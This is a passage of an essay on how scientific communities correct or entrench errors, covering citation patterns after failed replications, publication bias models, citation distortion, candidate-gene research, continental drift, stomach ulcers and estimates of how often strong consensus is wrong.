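In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated an average citation decline of 14% over 14 years, with the effect growing over time. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* examined four prominent findings that large groups of laboratories had contradicted. Citations became slightly less favourable, with fewer favourable ones and more unfavourable ones. By contrast, an analysis of replication projects in psychology, economics and general science journals, reported by Big Think, found that news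 of a failure had no significant effect on later citations.

Economists seem to react even less. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, 2023) examined 56 comments published in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2020, most of them challenges to earlier papers in the journal. After a comment appeared, the original paper averaged 74 citations a year and the comment 7. Citations of the originals did not visibly drop, even when the comment raised substantial problems. Authors writing in the *Review* and two other prominent journals referred to the original papers 205 times, but also mentioned the comment in only 41 of those cases. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2021) matched 204 replicated economics studies to similar unreplicated ones and also found no citation penalty, according to Ankel-Peters and colleagues.

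These results conflict less than they seem to. Citation counts vary a lot from year to year, so a 14% decline would be hard to detect in a small sample. It would be nearly impossible to see by looking at graphs, which is how Ankel-Peters and colleagues judged their 53 original papers. All the studies are consistent with a small decline in citations, but none found the large decline we would expect if scientists lowered their confidence as much as a well-powered failed replication warrants.

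Citations are an imperfect measure of belief. A paper may deserve to be cited for its method or its question after its main result has failed, and some citations are criticisms. Failures can also be ambiguous. When Ankel-Peters and colleagues asked original authors and their critics whether a paper's contribution had survived, they often disagreed. Many authors who cite a failed result probably don't know it failed. The Research on Research Institute's *Did you know this study was replicated?* explains that no central platform lists replications, so finding one means searching preprint servers and scattered websites.

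This limits what a layperson can infer from hearing a finding repeated. Continued citation is weak evidence that a finding has survived testing, because papers whose findings fail when tested keep most of their citations.

### Rewards for checking

Scientists respect careful work. In *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) asked 4,786 American adults, 428 students and 313 psychology researchers to compare a scientist whose results are boring but certain with one whose results are exciting but uncertain. All three groups preferred the boring scientist. Far more of the researchers considered the boring scientist better and more ethical, and they were more than twice as likely to say they *should* be like the boring scientist as like the exciting one. But by wide margins they expected the exciting scientist to get a job, keep it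 and be celebrated.

Ebersole and colleagues also asked people about a researcher whose finding had failed to replicate. People thought better of researchers who published their own failed replications than of those who had published only the original result, and thought worse of researchers who dismissed the failure. Members of the public were harshest on researchers who published an interesting result and moved on without following it up. The researchers surveyed were more forgiving, perhaps because so many scientists do this. The scenarios were hypothetical and the researchers surveyed were not a representative sample, but the results suggest that fear of disgrace is a poor reason for scientists to resist correction.

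Career incentives may discourage scientists from checking each other's work. In the 1980s more than 10% of the papers in the *American Economic Review* were comments on other papers, and the share has since fallen to 2% or 3%. Ankel-Peters and colleagues asked the journal's editors why. Orley Ashenfelter thought comments don't earn the same "points" as other publications when universities decide whom to give a permanent job. Robert Moffitt said that a critical comment leads to months of argument with the original authors, and that many people would rather write a new paper. Part of the decline came from a change in what the journal publishes, since most of the comments in the 1980s were about theory and it now publishes much more empirical work.

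The two researchers whose model of replication appeared earlier built another to explore where such incentives lead. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Smaldino and McElreath imagine 100 laboratories that compete by publishing positive results. Each has a level of effort, and more effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Their formula is:

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{power}}{1 + (1 - \text{power}) \times \text{effort}}$$

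With a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, the false-positive rate is the usual 5%. If one laboratory cuts its effort to 15, its rate rises to 20%. Suppose each laboratory tests 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true. On average, the careful laboratory gets 8 true positives and 4.5 false ones, while the careless one gets 8 true positives and 18 false ones. The careless laboratory therefore publishes about twice as much from the same number of tests, and it also has time to run more.

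In the model, an old laboratory occasionally closes and a new one opens that copies the methods of a highly successful laboratory, with small random changes. Laboratories that put in less effort publish more and get copied more, so over many generations effort collapses and false findings multiply, even though nobody cheats or intends to be careless.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost a hundred times what it would have gained by publishing a new one. Effort declined more slowly but still declined, even when half of all studies were replications, because the top positions go to whoever has published most without being caught. If other researchers check only 2% of findings, the careless laboratory has about a 70% chance that none of its 18 false findings will be checked.

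The model leaves out some of the protections in real science. Its laboratories never build on each other's results, so errors aren't caught that way, and no hiring committee reads the papers. It shows that replication alone won't necessarily stop standards from falling, but it can't show how far they have fallen. Smaldino and McElreath also reviewed sixty years of surveys of statistical power in the behavioural sciences and found no improvement, despite decades of complaints. This only weakly supports the model, which predicts a decline, but it suggests that scientists' good intentions were not enough to improve matters.

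### What has helped

If careers depend on positive results, one remedy is the registered report. Before anyone collects data, a journal reviews the study's plan and commits to publishing the results whether or not they are positive. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of the registered reports were replications of doubtful findings, which would lower the figure, but only about half of those that tested something new got a positive result.

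A gap this wide is hard to explain without a lot of selective reporting in ordinary papers, though researchers may also choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. A positive result therefore deserves more confidence in a registered report than in an ordinary paper, and a negative result in a registered report is useful because it probably wouldn't have been published otherwise. The comparison doesn't measure how many of the positive results would replicate.

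Journals can also encourage replications by stating that they will consider them. Psychology journals that did so were about eight times as likely to publish direct replications as those that didn't, although journals that already valued replication were presumably the first to adopt such a policy. The American Economic Association went further in 2018 by appointing a data editor, who checks that the code for every accepted paper reproduces its results. Ankel-Peters and colleagues doubt that these checks would have caught the deeper coding errors that some critics found in its journal.

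Another approach is to pay for checking. In 2017 the Dutch Research Council became the first national funder to offer grants for replication. It set aside three million euros and funded 24 projects, about 125,000 euros each (Derksen, Meirmans and colleagues, 2024, *Replication studies in the Netherlands*). Two reanalysed existing data and 22 collected new data, mostly in the social sciences. Applicants had to replicate "cornerstone" research, meaning work with substantial consequences for theory or policy. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, because an error in such work misleads many people, and in the social sciences people who use the result are less likely to expose the error.

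The grants produced replications, including some that would have been hard to pay for otherwise. Derksen and colleagues, many of whom carried out the replications, report that they often had to improve on the original study instead of copying it, and that it was difficult to make every step transparent. They leave the results of individual projects to separate papers and don't measure whether other scientists changed their minds. Going by the citation studies, a failed replication of a famous finding may need publicity as well as funding to change minds.

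## How do scientific communities come to agree on something false?

A failed replication can correct a field only if other researchers hear about it. Many negative results are never published, and others are published but then overlooked. A field can therefore come to agree on something false without fraud, industry money or a government that enforces a doctrine, as the Soviet Union did with Trofim Lysenko's biology. Scientists rarely treat a claim as settled until several studies support it, so false agreement requires something that biases many results, or misleads many readers, in the same direction.

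### When negative results go missing

Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, modelled how a claim becomes an accepted fact. Researchers test one claim repeatedly. Journals publish all the positive results but only some of the negative ones, because editors reject the rest or researchers never write them up. After each publication, readers revise their belief by Bayes's rule, until they are 99.9% sure that the claim is true or 99.9% sure that it is false. Their only mistake is that they don't realise negative results are missing.

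Suppose a claim is false, and the tests of it have a power of 0.6 and a false-positive rate of 5%. Readers multiply the odds by 12 (0.6/0.05) for each positive result and divide them by about 2.4 (0.95/0.4) for each negative one. Three positive results in a row take the claim from even odds to 1,728 to 1, enough for readers to accept it as fact. If journals published everything, this would rarely happen, because about 95 of every 100 tests would be negative. The table shows how the odds change over 100 tests, with a typical mix of results, when journals publish fewer of them.

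| Share of negative results published | Positive results in print | Negative results in print | Odds that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 95 | fall to practically zero |
| 20% | 5 | 19 | divided by 55 |
| 10% | 5 | 9.5 | multiplied by 67 |
| 5% | 5 | 4.75 | multiplied by about 4,100 |

If negative results are less than about 15% as likely as positive ones to be published, new studies on average move readers towards the false claim. Luck matters near this threshold, and Nissen and colleagues found that with these error rates a false claim will probably become accepted fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely as positive ones to be published. True claims are much safer, because they get about 60 positive results in 100 tests and leaving the negative ones unpublished only helps them.

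Demanding more evidence often fails as a remedy, because if each study moves belief the wrong way on average, more studies make the wrong outcome more certain. P-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result, does even more damage. If it raises the real false-positive rate to 25% while readers still assume 5%, the break-even point in this example, meaning the share of negative results that journals must publish, rises from 15% to 96%.

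The real share is hard to measure, because researchers can't count studies they don't know about. Drug trials are an exception, since companies register them with the American drug regulator, the FDA. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant trials. Of the 38 with positive results, 37 appeared in journals as positive. Of the 24 with negative results, only 3 appeared as negative, and another 5 appeared as positive. The FDA had all of these results on file, so in this case an official body knew more than the journals' readers.

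Psychology may publish an even smaller share of its negative results. If unpublished negative results explained the whole gap between ordinary papers (96% positive) and registered reports (44% positive), journals would be publishing only about 3% of negative results. The true share is probably higher, because other things explain some of the gap.

A reader who knows about the bias can correct for it. If only a tenth of negative results are published, a published positive result should multiply the odds in this example by 2.7 instead of 12, and a published negative one should divide them by about 10 instead of 2.4. So in a field like that, one published failure should count for more than two published successes.

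Fields also have some natural protection against false claims, because a negative result becomes more newsworthy as a claim gains acceptance. Evolutionary ecologists once proposed that animals with more symmetrical bodies mate more successfully. The first papers all reported strong associations, but an increasing share of later ones found none. When Nissen and colleagues let the chance of publishing a negative result rise with confidence in the claim, fewer false claims were accepted as facts in many of their scenarios. They also note that a false claim accepted as fact eventually conflicts with other facts, and that researchers can then build their reputations by overturning it.

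### How citations can hide published evidence

Even published contrary results have no effect if nobody mentions them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced how this happened with a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many specialists believed that patients' muscle fibres produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures the fibres. At least 200 papers called this likely or an established fact.

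Greenberg searched 766 papers for statements about beta amyloid and related molecules in the disease, and found them in 242. He recorded which papers each statement cited and whether each citation supported the claim, criticised it or was neutral, which gave him a network of 675 citations. He then identified the ten most authoritative papers, using an algorithm like those search engines use to find authoritative web pages. All ten took the claim to be true, but only four contained data on it, and all four came from the same laboratory.

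Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. Three came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients between them and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy contains thousands. Two more came from the laboratory behind the four supportive papers, and reported that some of the molecules also appear in other muscle diseases. The four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to these ten papers, although nobody had refuted the data in the other six.

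Review articles made the imbalance worse. A citation path is a chain in which one paper cites a second, which cites a third, and 95% of all paths in the network ran through four reviews by a single research group. Some authors also misreported the papers they cited. One paper had found no beta amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Another had suggested that beta amyloid deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that they come first. Greenberg obtained nine successful grant proposals that mentioned the claim and found similar distortions in eight of them.

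Scientific communities can come to agree on something false without anyone being dishonest. In the lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher who studies children's language problems admits to regularly citing three twin studies that agreed with each other while forgetting a fourth that didn't. The researcher had collaborated with the people behind the fourth study and knew its results well.

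Greenberg suggests that the belief spread as an information cascade. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025) explains such cascades in *Beliefs and Social Networks* with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person in a line privately draws three marbles and then announces which colour they think is more common in the bag. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the first three people have all said red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels your evidence, and the second person's answer makes red slightly more likely. So you say red too, and so does everyone after you, whatever they draw. The whole line can be wrong even though each person reasoned well, because the later announcements contain no new information.

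A paper with patient data is like a draw from the bag, while a review that repeats the claim is like an announcement. Someone who counted the 200 papers asserting the claim would have greatly overestimated how much evidence there was. Zollman also describes a model of why corrections spread less widely than the original mistake. The model assumes that only people who have already heard the false idea take up the correction and pass it on.

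Greenberg studied what specialists believed and didn't test whether they were right. He also chose the claim himself, so we can't tell from his work how often this happens. The field was small, which made it easier for one group's reviews to dominate it. But he also tried removing the bias by changing the network so that every supportive statement acknowledged the critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too.

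### One gene, hundreds of papers

The most expensive shared mistake in recent psychiatry probably concerned a gene that helps carry serotonin into brain cells. Researchers had already linked serotonin to mood, so the gene was a sensible place to look for a cause of depression. According to an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, the gene inspired at least 450 papers over two decades. The most influential appeared in *Science* in 2003 and reported that people with one variant of the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Dryden (2017) reported for Washington University in St. Louis that other researchers had since cited that paper more than 4,000 times and published about 100 further studies of the same idea.

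In 2019 a team of geneticists tested this gene and 17 other popular candidates in samples of between 62,000 and 443,000 people. They registered their main analyses in advance, tried several definitions of depression, and looked for effects of the genes alone and in combination with trauma or poverty. The serotonin variant had no detectable effect of either kind. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes. One of the others showed a link in one large sample but not in the second.

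Defenders of the earlier work had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The 2019 team responded by confirming that their data could detect a known cause, since childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 66%. They also simulated replacing half of the diagnoses and half of the trauma reports with coin tosses, and found that they would still almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to find.

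The earlier studies made the same mistake because they all assumed that a common variant could have a large effect, and so they used samples that were far too small. A study would need about 34,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the strongest single signal from a large search of the whole genome. In a review of 103 studies of how genes and environments interact, the median sample was 345. A study of that size would have about a 6% chance of detecting a signal that strong, barely above its 5% chance of reporting an effect when none existed. A positive result was therefore almost worthless as evidence, and repeating the study at the same size couldn't fix that.

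The same review found that 96% of new findings were significant but only 27% of attempted replications were, and that replications that found nothing tended to be larger than those that succeeded. We would expect this if researchers were publishing false positives and withholding many of their failures. Pooling the published studies didn't reliably expose the problem. *The Genetics of Major Depression* lists 26 candidate genes examined in pooled analyses, seven of which, including the serotonin gene, had come out significant in at least one.

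However, geneticists never came close to unanimity. Critics had warned since the 1990s that such findings were probably false, and a pooled analysis of nearly 39,000 people had failed to support the 2003 claim before the 2019 study. A layperson who asked whether nearly all competent geneticists accepted the claim would have learned that they didn't, but one who counted papers or citations would have been badly misled. The belief is also disappearing slowly. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a recent systematic review, still collects studies of single candidate genes, although it concedes that any one variant is unlikely to have a large, dependable effect.

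### Can scientists share results too quickly?

Sharing all evidence at once doesn't always help scientists avoid false agreement, even if hidden evidence is one cause of it. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman found a situation in which such sharing makes scientists less likely to reach the truth.

He imagines four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one whose success rate they already know. They give the new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better, and each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both get results that count slightly against it, with a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6. If all four share their results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody favours the new treatment any more, so nobody tests it again, and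 the mistake becomes permanent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have given the new treatment about a 56% chance and kept testing it.

Zollman then simulated larger groups thousands of times. In some groups, every researcher saw everyone else's results. In others, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only two neighbours' results. The rings found the better treatment more often but took much longer, because results favouring it spread as slowly as results against it.

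Ten years later, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of values. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank when the groups were larger or collected more data at a time. With 100 researchers and the original 50.1%, the fully connected group found the better treatment in 99.1% of runs and took an average of 20 rounds, while the ring found it in every run and took an average of 1,977.

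The effect appears in the model only when the problem is hard, the group is small and there is little data. In Zollman's original setting, it also matters very little in practice, since settling on the worse treatment harms only one patient in a thousand. For fields that do face this danger, Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that some researchers keep testing the less popular option, or that everyone require more data before giving up on it. Scientists can keep sharing results under either approach.

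The part of Zollman's work that has survived is the claim that a community facing a hard problem benefits from keeping a range of opinions for a while. In his 2025 review, he accepts that the benefit depends on how hard the problem is, and reports several laboratory experiments in which groups sometimes did better when their members saw less of each other's work.

### Stomach ulcers

Philosophers have often used stomach ulcers as a real example of Zollman's effect. According to many histories, summarised in Šešelja and Straßer's *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, researchers pursued two explanations side by side from the late nineteenth century until 1954, stomach acid and bacteria. Then the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria, probably because he used a stain that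 shows them poorly. In the usual telling, this one study led researchers to abandon the bacterial explanation for a generation.

Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this by analysing what researchers wrote about the causes of ulcers in the decade before Palmer's paper. They found that the field had already mostly abandoned the bacterial hypothesis. If they are right, Palmer's study confirmed an existing opinion, and ulcers are a poor example of a community that went wrong because a negative result spread too quickly.

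By the 1970s nearly all specialists thought that excess acid was the main cause of ulcers, often with help from stress. They had some good evidence, since drugs that reduce acid heal ulcers and acid does contribute to the damage. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the drugs, which suggested that something else was involved. The belief that bacteria played no part had much weaker support, because many doctors assumed that nothing could live in stomach acid and few had looked. One dissenter, the Greek doctor John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, and his country's medical authorities fined him for it.

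In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren noticed curved bacteria in stomach samples. He and another doctor, Barry Marshall, examined 100 patients and found the bacteria in 58 of them, including nearly all of those with ulcers. They published their results in *The Lancet* in 1984 but couldn't yet show whether the bacteria caused ulcers or merely settled in damaged tissue. Doubt was reasonable because most people who carry the bacteria never get an ulcer, and aspirin and similar painkillers can cause ulcers in people who don't carry them.

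Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria and got an inflamed stomach, although the popular story says he gave himself an ulcer and settled the matter. His experiment showed that the bacteria can cause disease, but not that they cause ulcers. Clinical trials over the next decade provided that evidence. Ulcers seldom returned in patients whose infection had been cured, but often returned in the others. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected patients with ulcers.

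The field therefore neglected the right answer for about forty years, but took only about ten to accept it once Warren and Marshall had published good evidence. A leading journal printed their work and other laboratories soon took it up, which does not fit well with the story of an establishment that refused to listen. The long delay before 1979 is more troubling, because agreement that bacteria were irrelevant looked like the result of testing when hardly anyone was still testing the idea.

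### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. He pointed to the matching coastlines of Africa and South America, similar rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic, and traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot. Most geologists rejected the idea for about fifty years.

Opposition to continental drift was strongest in the United States, where most of the American speakers at a 1926 symposium in New York argued against it. Opinion was more divided elsewhere. Two eminent geologists, Arthur Holmes of Britain and Alexander du Toit of South Africa, supported Wegener. Geologists who rejected drift also disagreed about what had happened instead. Some thought that land bridges had once joined the continents and later sunk, although Wegener had correctly objected that continental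 rock is too light to sink into the ocean floor. Most geologists rejected drift, including a very large majority in America, but the world's competent geologists were not close to unanimous.

Wegener's lack of a mechanism does not seem to fully explain why geologists rejected continental drift, though popular accounts usually give that reason. The forces he suggested, from the tides and the Earth's rotation, were far too weak to move a continent. But around 1930 Holmes proposed that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents, which is close to the modern view, and he won over few opponents. In the 1960s geologists accepted that the continents move while they were still arguing about what drives them. The historian Naomi Oreskes has argued that American geologists also disliked Wegener's way of reasoning, because he seemed to start with a theory and then collect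 evidence for it.

The popular story also overstates how much Wegener got right. He thought the continents ploughed through the ocean floor, but the two move together as parts of larger plates. He also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving west by ten metres a year or more, hundreds of times too fast. His critics were right about both the forces and the measurements, but they were wrong to treat the failure of his explanation as strong evidence that the continents did not move.

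The decisive evidence lay on the ocean floor, which nobody could survey in detail until after the Second World War. In the 1950s, magnetism in old rocks began to suggest that the continents had moved relative to one another. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new ocean floor forms at undersea ridges, spreads outward, and records each reversal of the Earth's magnetic field. If so, the floor should have matching magnetic stripes on either side of a ridge. By 1966 surveys had found striking examples of this pattern, and within a few years most geologists changed their minds, including many who had spent their careers opposing continental drift.

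Someone who accepted the majority view of continental drift in 1930 would have been wrong, but had good reason not to be very confident. Many of the best-informed dissenters worked in the southern continents, where the matching rocks and glacial deposits are easiest to see. Du Toit had travelled to South America in 1923 to compare its rocks with those he knew in South Africa, and few of the Americans who rejected drift had made a similar comparison.

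## How often is a strong scientific consensus wrong?

Most geologists rejected continental drift, but a well-informed minority did not, so the episode is a poor example of a near-unanimous consensus being wrong. Naomi Oreskes, a historian who studied it, thinks that other famous scientific errors also had well-informed dissenters. She uses this in a general defence of science, arguing that people should trust the agreement of a certain kind of community.

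### Trusting a community

In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an extract from her 2019 book, Oreskes reports that historians and philosophers broadly agree there is no single scientific method. She therefore bases trust in science partly on scientists' expertise. They spend their careers studying the world, as plumbers spend theirs on pipes, and both have a record of success that outsiders can see. She also bases it on the procedures that scientific communities use to stop any one person's biases from deciding the outcome, including peer review and academic tenure, which she compares to a licence.

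Kuykendall (2022) explains in *Review of Naomi Oreskes’s why trust science?* that Oreskes treats consensus as a stand-in for knowledge because nobody has a separate list of true answers to check it against. For its consensus to serve this purpose, the community has to be diverse, open about how it works and willing to take up criticism. These requirements build on Longino's conditions for useful criticism.

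Oreskes discusses five cases that sceptics use against science, including eugenics and the American rejection of continental drift. Another is Edward Clarke's "limited energy" theory, which rested on a study of seven women and was used to oppose higher education for women. In each case she finds warning signs visible at the time, such as dissenting experts, poor evidence or neglected data. She concludes that when scientists seemed to agree on something false, there was usually no real consensus, because informed critics existed.

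Jon Krosnick, a commentator on the book, raised failed replications and questionable research practices. Oreskes replied that most of the troubling examples are single studies, whereas she recommends trusting a consensus that rests on many. Her reply is fair, but hundreds of papers supported the claim about the serotonin gene, so the number of studies matters less than whether they could all have made the same mistake.

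Her treatment of past errors also risks making the theory untestable. Nearly every claim has dissenters, including true ones. A few scientists went on denying that HIV causes AIDS long after the evidence was overwhelming. If any dissent is enough to disqualify a consensus that failed, but similar dissent doesn't disqualify one that succeeded, no historical case could count against the theory. To test it, someone has to say in advance how much dissent disqualifies a consensus.

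### A rule with no known exceptions

In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that a claim will never be overturned if at least 95% of the relevant scientific community would call it a scientific fact, and that community is large, international and diverse. He says that nobody has ever overturned a claim that met this standard, "despite enormous opportunity".

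Vickers's examples include the claims that smoking causes cancer and that humans evolved from apes that lived several million years ago. The standard is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so a claim with 80% support may well be true even though it doesn't meet the standard. It applies to single statements, not whole subjects. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to reviewers, Vickers grants that specialists still argue about what cancer is and how to classify it. He chooses statements loose enough to survive any likely discovery. Biologists may revise their account of how smoking causes cancer without giving up the claim that it does.

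This makes the rule more plausible, but it also means the rule applies to fewer claims. A reader can rely on "smoking causes cancer" but can't be as confident in a particular estimate of the risk from five cigarettes a day.

How much can a perfect record tell us? Suppose each claim that meets the standard has a 3% chance of turning out false. A hundred independent claims would then all survive with probability 0.97^100, or about 5%. So if someone checks 100 claims and finds no failures, a failure rate above 3% is hard to believe. In general, with no failures in N independent cases, the highest rate p that the record leaves reasonably open comes from

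$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Independent cases, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The first row matters because Vickers lists 30 examples of established facts. He chose them because they are facts, but even a random sample of 30 with no failures would not rule out a failure rate of nearly one in ten. His stronger evidence is that he and his critics have searched the history of science for an exception and found none that he accepts. That search covers far more than 30 claims, but nobody knows how many.

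The statements scientists agree on are also not independent. Thousands of statements in a chemistry textbook assume that matter consists of atoms, and if there were no atoms, they would all be wrong. So they may count as only a handful of cases in the formula.

### Who picks the cases?

The most obvious candidate for an exception is late nineteenth-century physics. Physicists were almost certain that a medium, the aether, carried light through space. James Clerk Maxwell wrote in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* in the 1870s that there could be no doubt about it.

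Vickers answers that these physicists were not a diverse community. At least 99% were men, and most were wealthy and came from a few Western countries. He adds that he can make his criteria as strict as he likes, because his rule doesn't have to cover every fact. That is logically correct, but stricter criteria also exclude cases in which the rule could have failed. Few scientific communities had many women or many members outside Europe and North America until the last fifty or sixty years. Geologists took about fifty years to accept that continents move, so a record of that length is barely long enough to reveal a persistent error.

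One of the reviewers, David Harker, wondered whether a more diverse community might have agreed on the same mistakes. Vickers thinks it would have been more cautious, and cites research that found men more overconfident than women, including a study of stock-market investors. This is weak evidence about physics. Women trained in Cambridge or Berlin in 1880 would have learned about the aether from the same textbooks as the men, and would probably have found the shared assumption just as hard to see.

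Stomach ulcers are harder to classify. Perhaps fewer than 95% of specialists in 1975 would have called it an established fact that bacteria play no part in causing them, since few had looked into it, but nobody asked them. For most of history, historians can only guess whether a consensus passed 95%, and knowing whether it turned out to be right can bias their guess.

Hindsight can hide failures of scientific consensus even when historians are honest, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose there have been 1,000 strong consensuses and 20 of them, or 2%, were false. A historian examines those 20 closely and, in each case, has a 95% chance of finding a reason to say it was never a strong consensus. The historian then has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of explaining away all 20. That would leave a record of 980 cases with no failures, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure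 rate, about a seventh of the true rate.

A fairer test would apply the rule before anyone looked at the outcomes. For example, researchers could draw claims at random from the reference books of 1960, judge how well that decade's literature supported each one, and only then check which have survived. Without such a test, Vickers's record is good evidence that failures are uncommon, but it can't support a figure like one in a thousand.

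### Successful theories that were false

The philosopher Larry Laudan drew a much gloomier conclusion from the same history. He argued against scientific realism, roughly the view that the success of our best theories would be a miracle unless they were at least approximately true. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) counts a theory as successful if it has explained a good range of things and led to confirmed predictions. By that measure, many theories succeeded although the things they were about don't exist. In the 1830s and 1840s, physicists used an electrical fluid to explain why oppositely charged bodies attract each other. Chemists had earlier explained burning by the release of phlogiston. Theories about the aether are another example.

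Besides successful theories that were false, Laudan describes unsuccessful ones whose central claims were right. Eighteenth-century chemists mostly gave up on atoms because atomic theories worked so badly, and Wegener's theory of continental drift was, by Laudan's reckoning, a failure for about thirty years.

Laudan's list of successful theories that were false can't be used to estimate how often a near-unanimous consensus fails, though it might lead someone to expect today's successful theories to prove false too. He gives no failure rate because he doesn't count the successful theories that have lasted, and he says himself that a proper test would need a much wider search of the historical record. He also doesn't select theories by how many scientists accepted them as fact.

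It does show which part of a consensus is most at risk. When physicists abandoned the aether, they kept the finding that light behaves as a wave, along with most of the mathematics describing it, but gave up their account of what was waving. Realists usually reply to Laudan along these lines, arguing that a theory's successes often didn't depend on its false parts. Alai, in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, gives the example of Laplace's prediction of the speed of sound in air. Laplace used a theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, but he could have made the prediction without assuming the fluid. Alai admits, however, that scientists can usually tell which parts were unnecessary only after the theory has failed.

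Alai also tries to show with numbers that a risky prediction can justify a consensus. In the 1840s, Adams and Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravitation to predict the position of an unknown planet, and astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of that position. A random guess would come that close one time in 180. Alai concludes that their hypotheses had a 179 in 180 probability of being true.

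This is the base-rate fallacy again. If a true theory was sure to predict correctly, the likelihood ratio is 180, and a theory that started at odds of 1 to 100 would rise only to 1.8 to 1, a probability of 64%. Many independent successful predictions of this kind would still make a very strong case. Yet Newton's theory had many of them, and Le Verrier later used it to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by predicting another planet, Vulcan. That planet did not exist, and the orbit was explained by Einstein's theory, which replaced Newton's.

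### Three failures in 250

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander made one of the few attempts to put a number on the failure rate, in Slate Star Codex's *How Common Are Science Failures?*. He wanted a starting probability for human-caused climate change that a person with no knowledge of climatology could use. His question was how often a whole field gets one of its basic theories, or paradigms, badly wrong. He counted a case only if it met four conditions:

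1. It happened after 1900.
2. It concerned one of the fundamental theories of an entire field.
3. The right answer was well known, and scientists refused to listen to a large group of people, mostly outsiders, who were pressing it for roughly the right reasons.
4. Everyone now agrees that the scientists were wrong.

Alexander could think of three cases in which a strong scientific consensus was wrong. Soviet biologists adopted Lysenko's theories under political pressure, psychoanalysis dominated psychiatry from about 1930 to 1980, and many behaviourist psychologists denied that thoughts and feelings exist. He guessed that there are about fifty fields as important as genetics or psychology, each with room for about five such paradigms in a century. Three failures out of 250 paradigms is a rate of 1.2%. He added three present-day theories that he suspected were wrong but didn't name, and another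 three in case he had spotted only half of them, which raised the rate to 3.6%.

Every number in this estimate is soft, so it's worth seeing how far the answer moves.

| Assumption | Failures | Paradigms | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's first count | 3 | 250 | 1.2% |
| With suspected and unnoticed failures | 9 | 250 | 3.6% |
| The same, with ten paradigms per field | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| The same, with two paradigms per field | 9 | 100 | 9% |
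| First count, in genetics, psychiatry and psychology only | 3 | 15 | 20% |

The last row comes from an objection by one of Alexander's readers. Two of the three failures are from the area he knows best, and the third is unusually famous, so other fields may have failed as often without his hearing about it. The 235 paradigms with no known failure may therefore include many that he was in no position to judge. The 20% figure overcorrects, because it keeps only the fields where he found a failure. He also invited readers to name cases he had missed, and complained that many of their suggestions didn't meet his third or fourth condition.

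The third condition leaves out honest mistakes, where nobody had the right answer yet or the evidence wasn't available. That suits Alexander's purpose, since he was asking whether politics or conformity could have corrupted climatology. But someone who relies on a false theory is just as wrong whether its supporters were stubborn or unlucky. Adding ten honest mistakes on the same scale would raise the rate from 3.6% to 7.6%.

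But none of the three failures Alexander lists comes close to meeting Vickers's standard. Lysenko's theories prevailed in one country and its allies while geneticists elsewhere rejected them, and psychoanalysis and behaviourism were rivals that each had plenty of critics. Alexander's figures therefore describe dominant theories in general. They suggest a starting probability above 90% that such a theory is right, with a lower figure for psychology and a higher one for a near-unanimous, international consensus.

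### How long do the mavericks wait?

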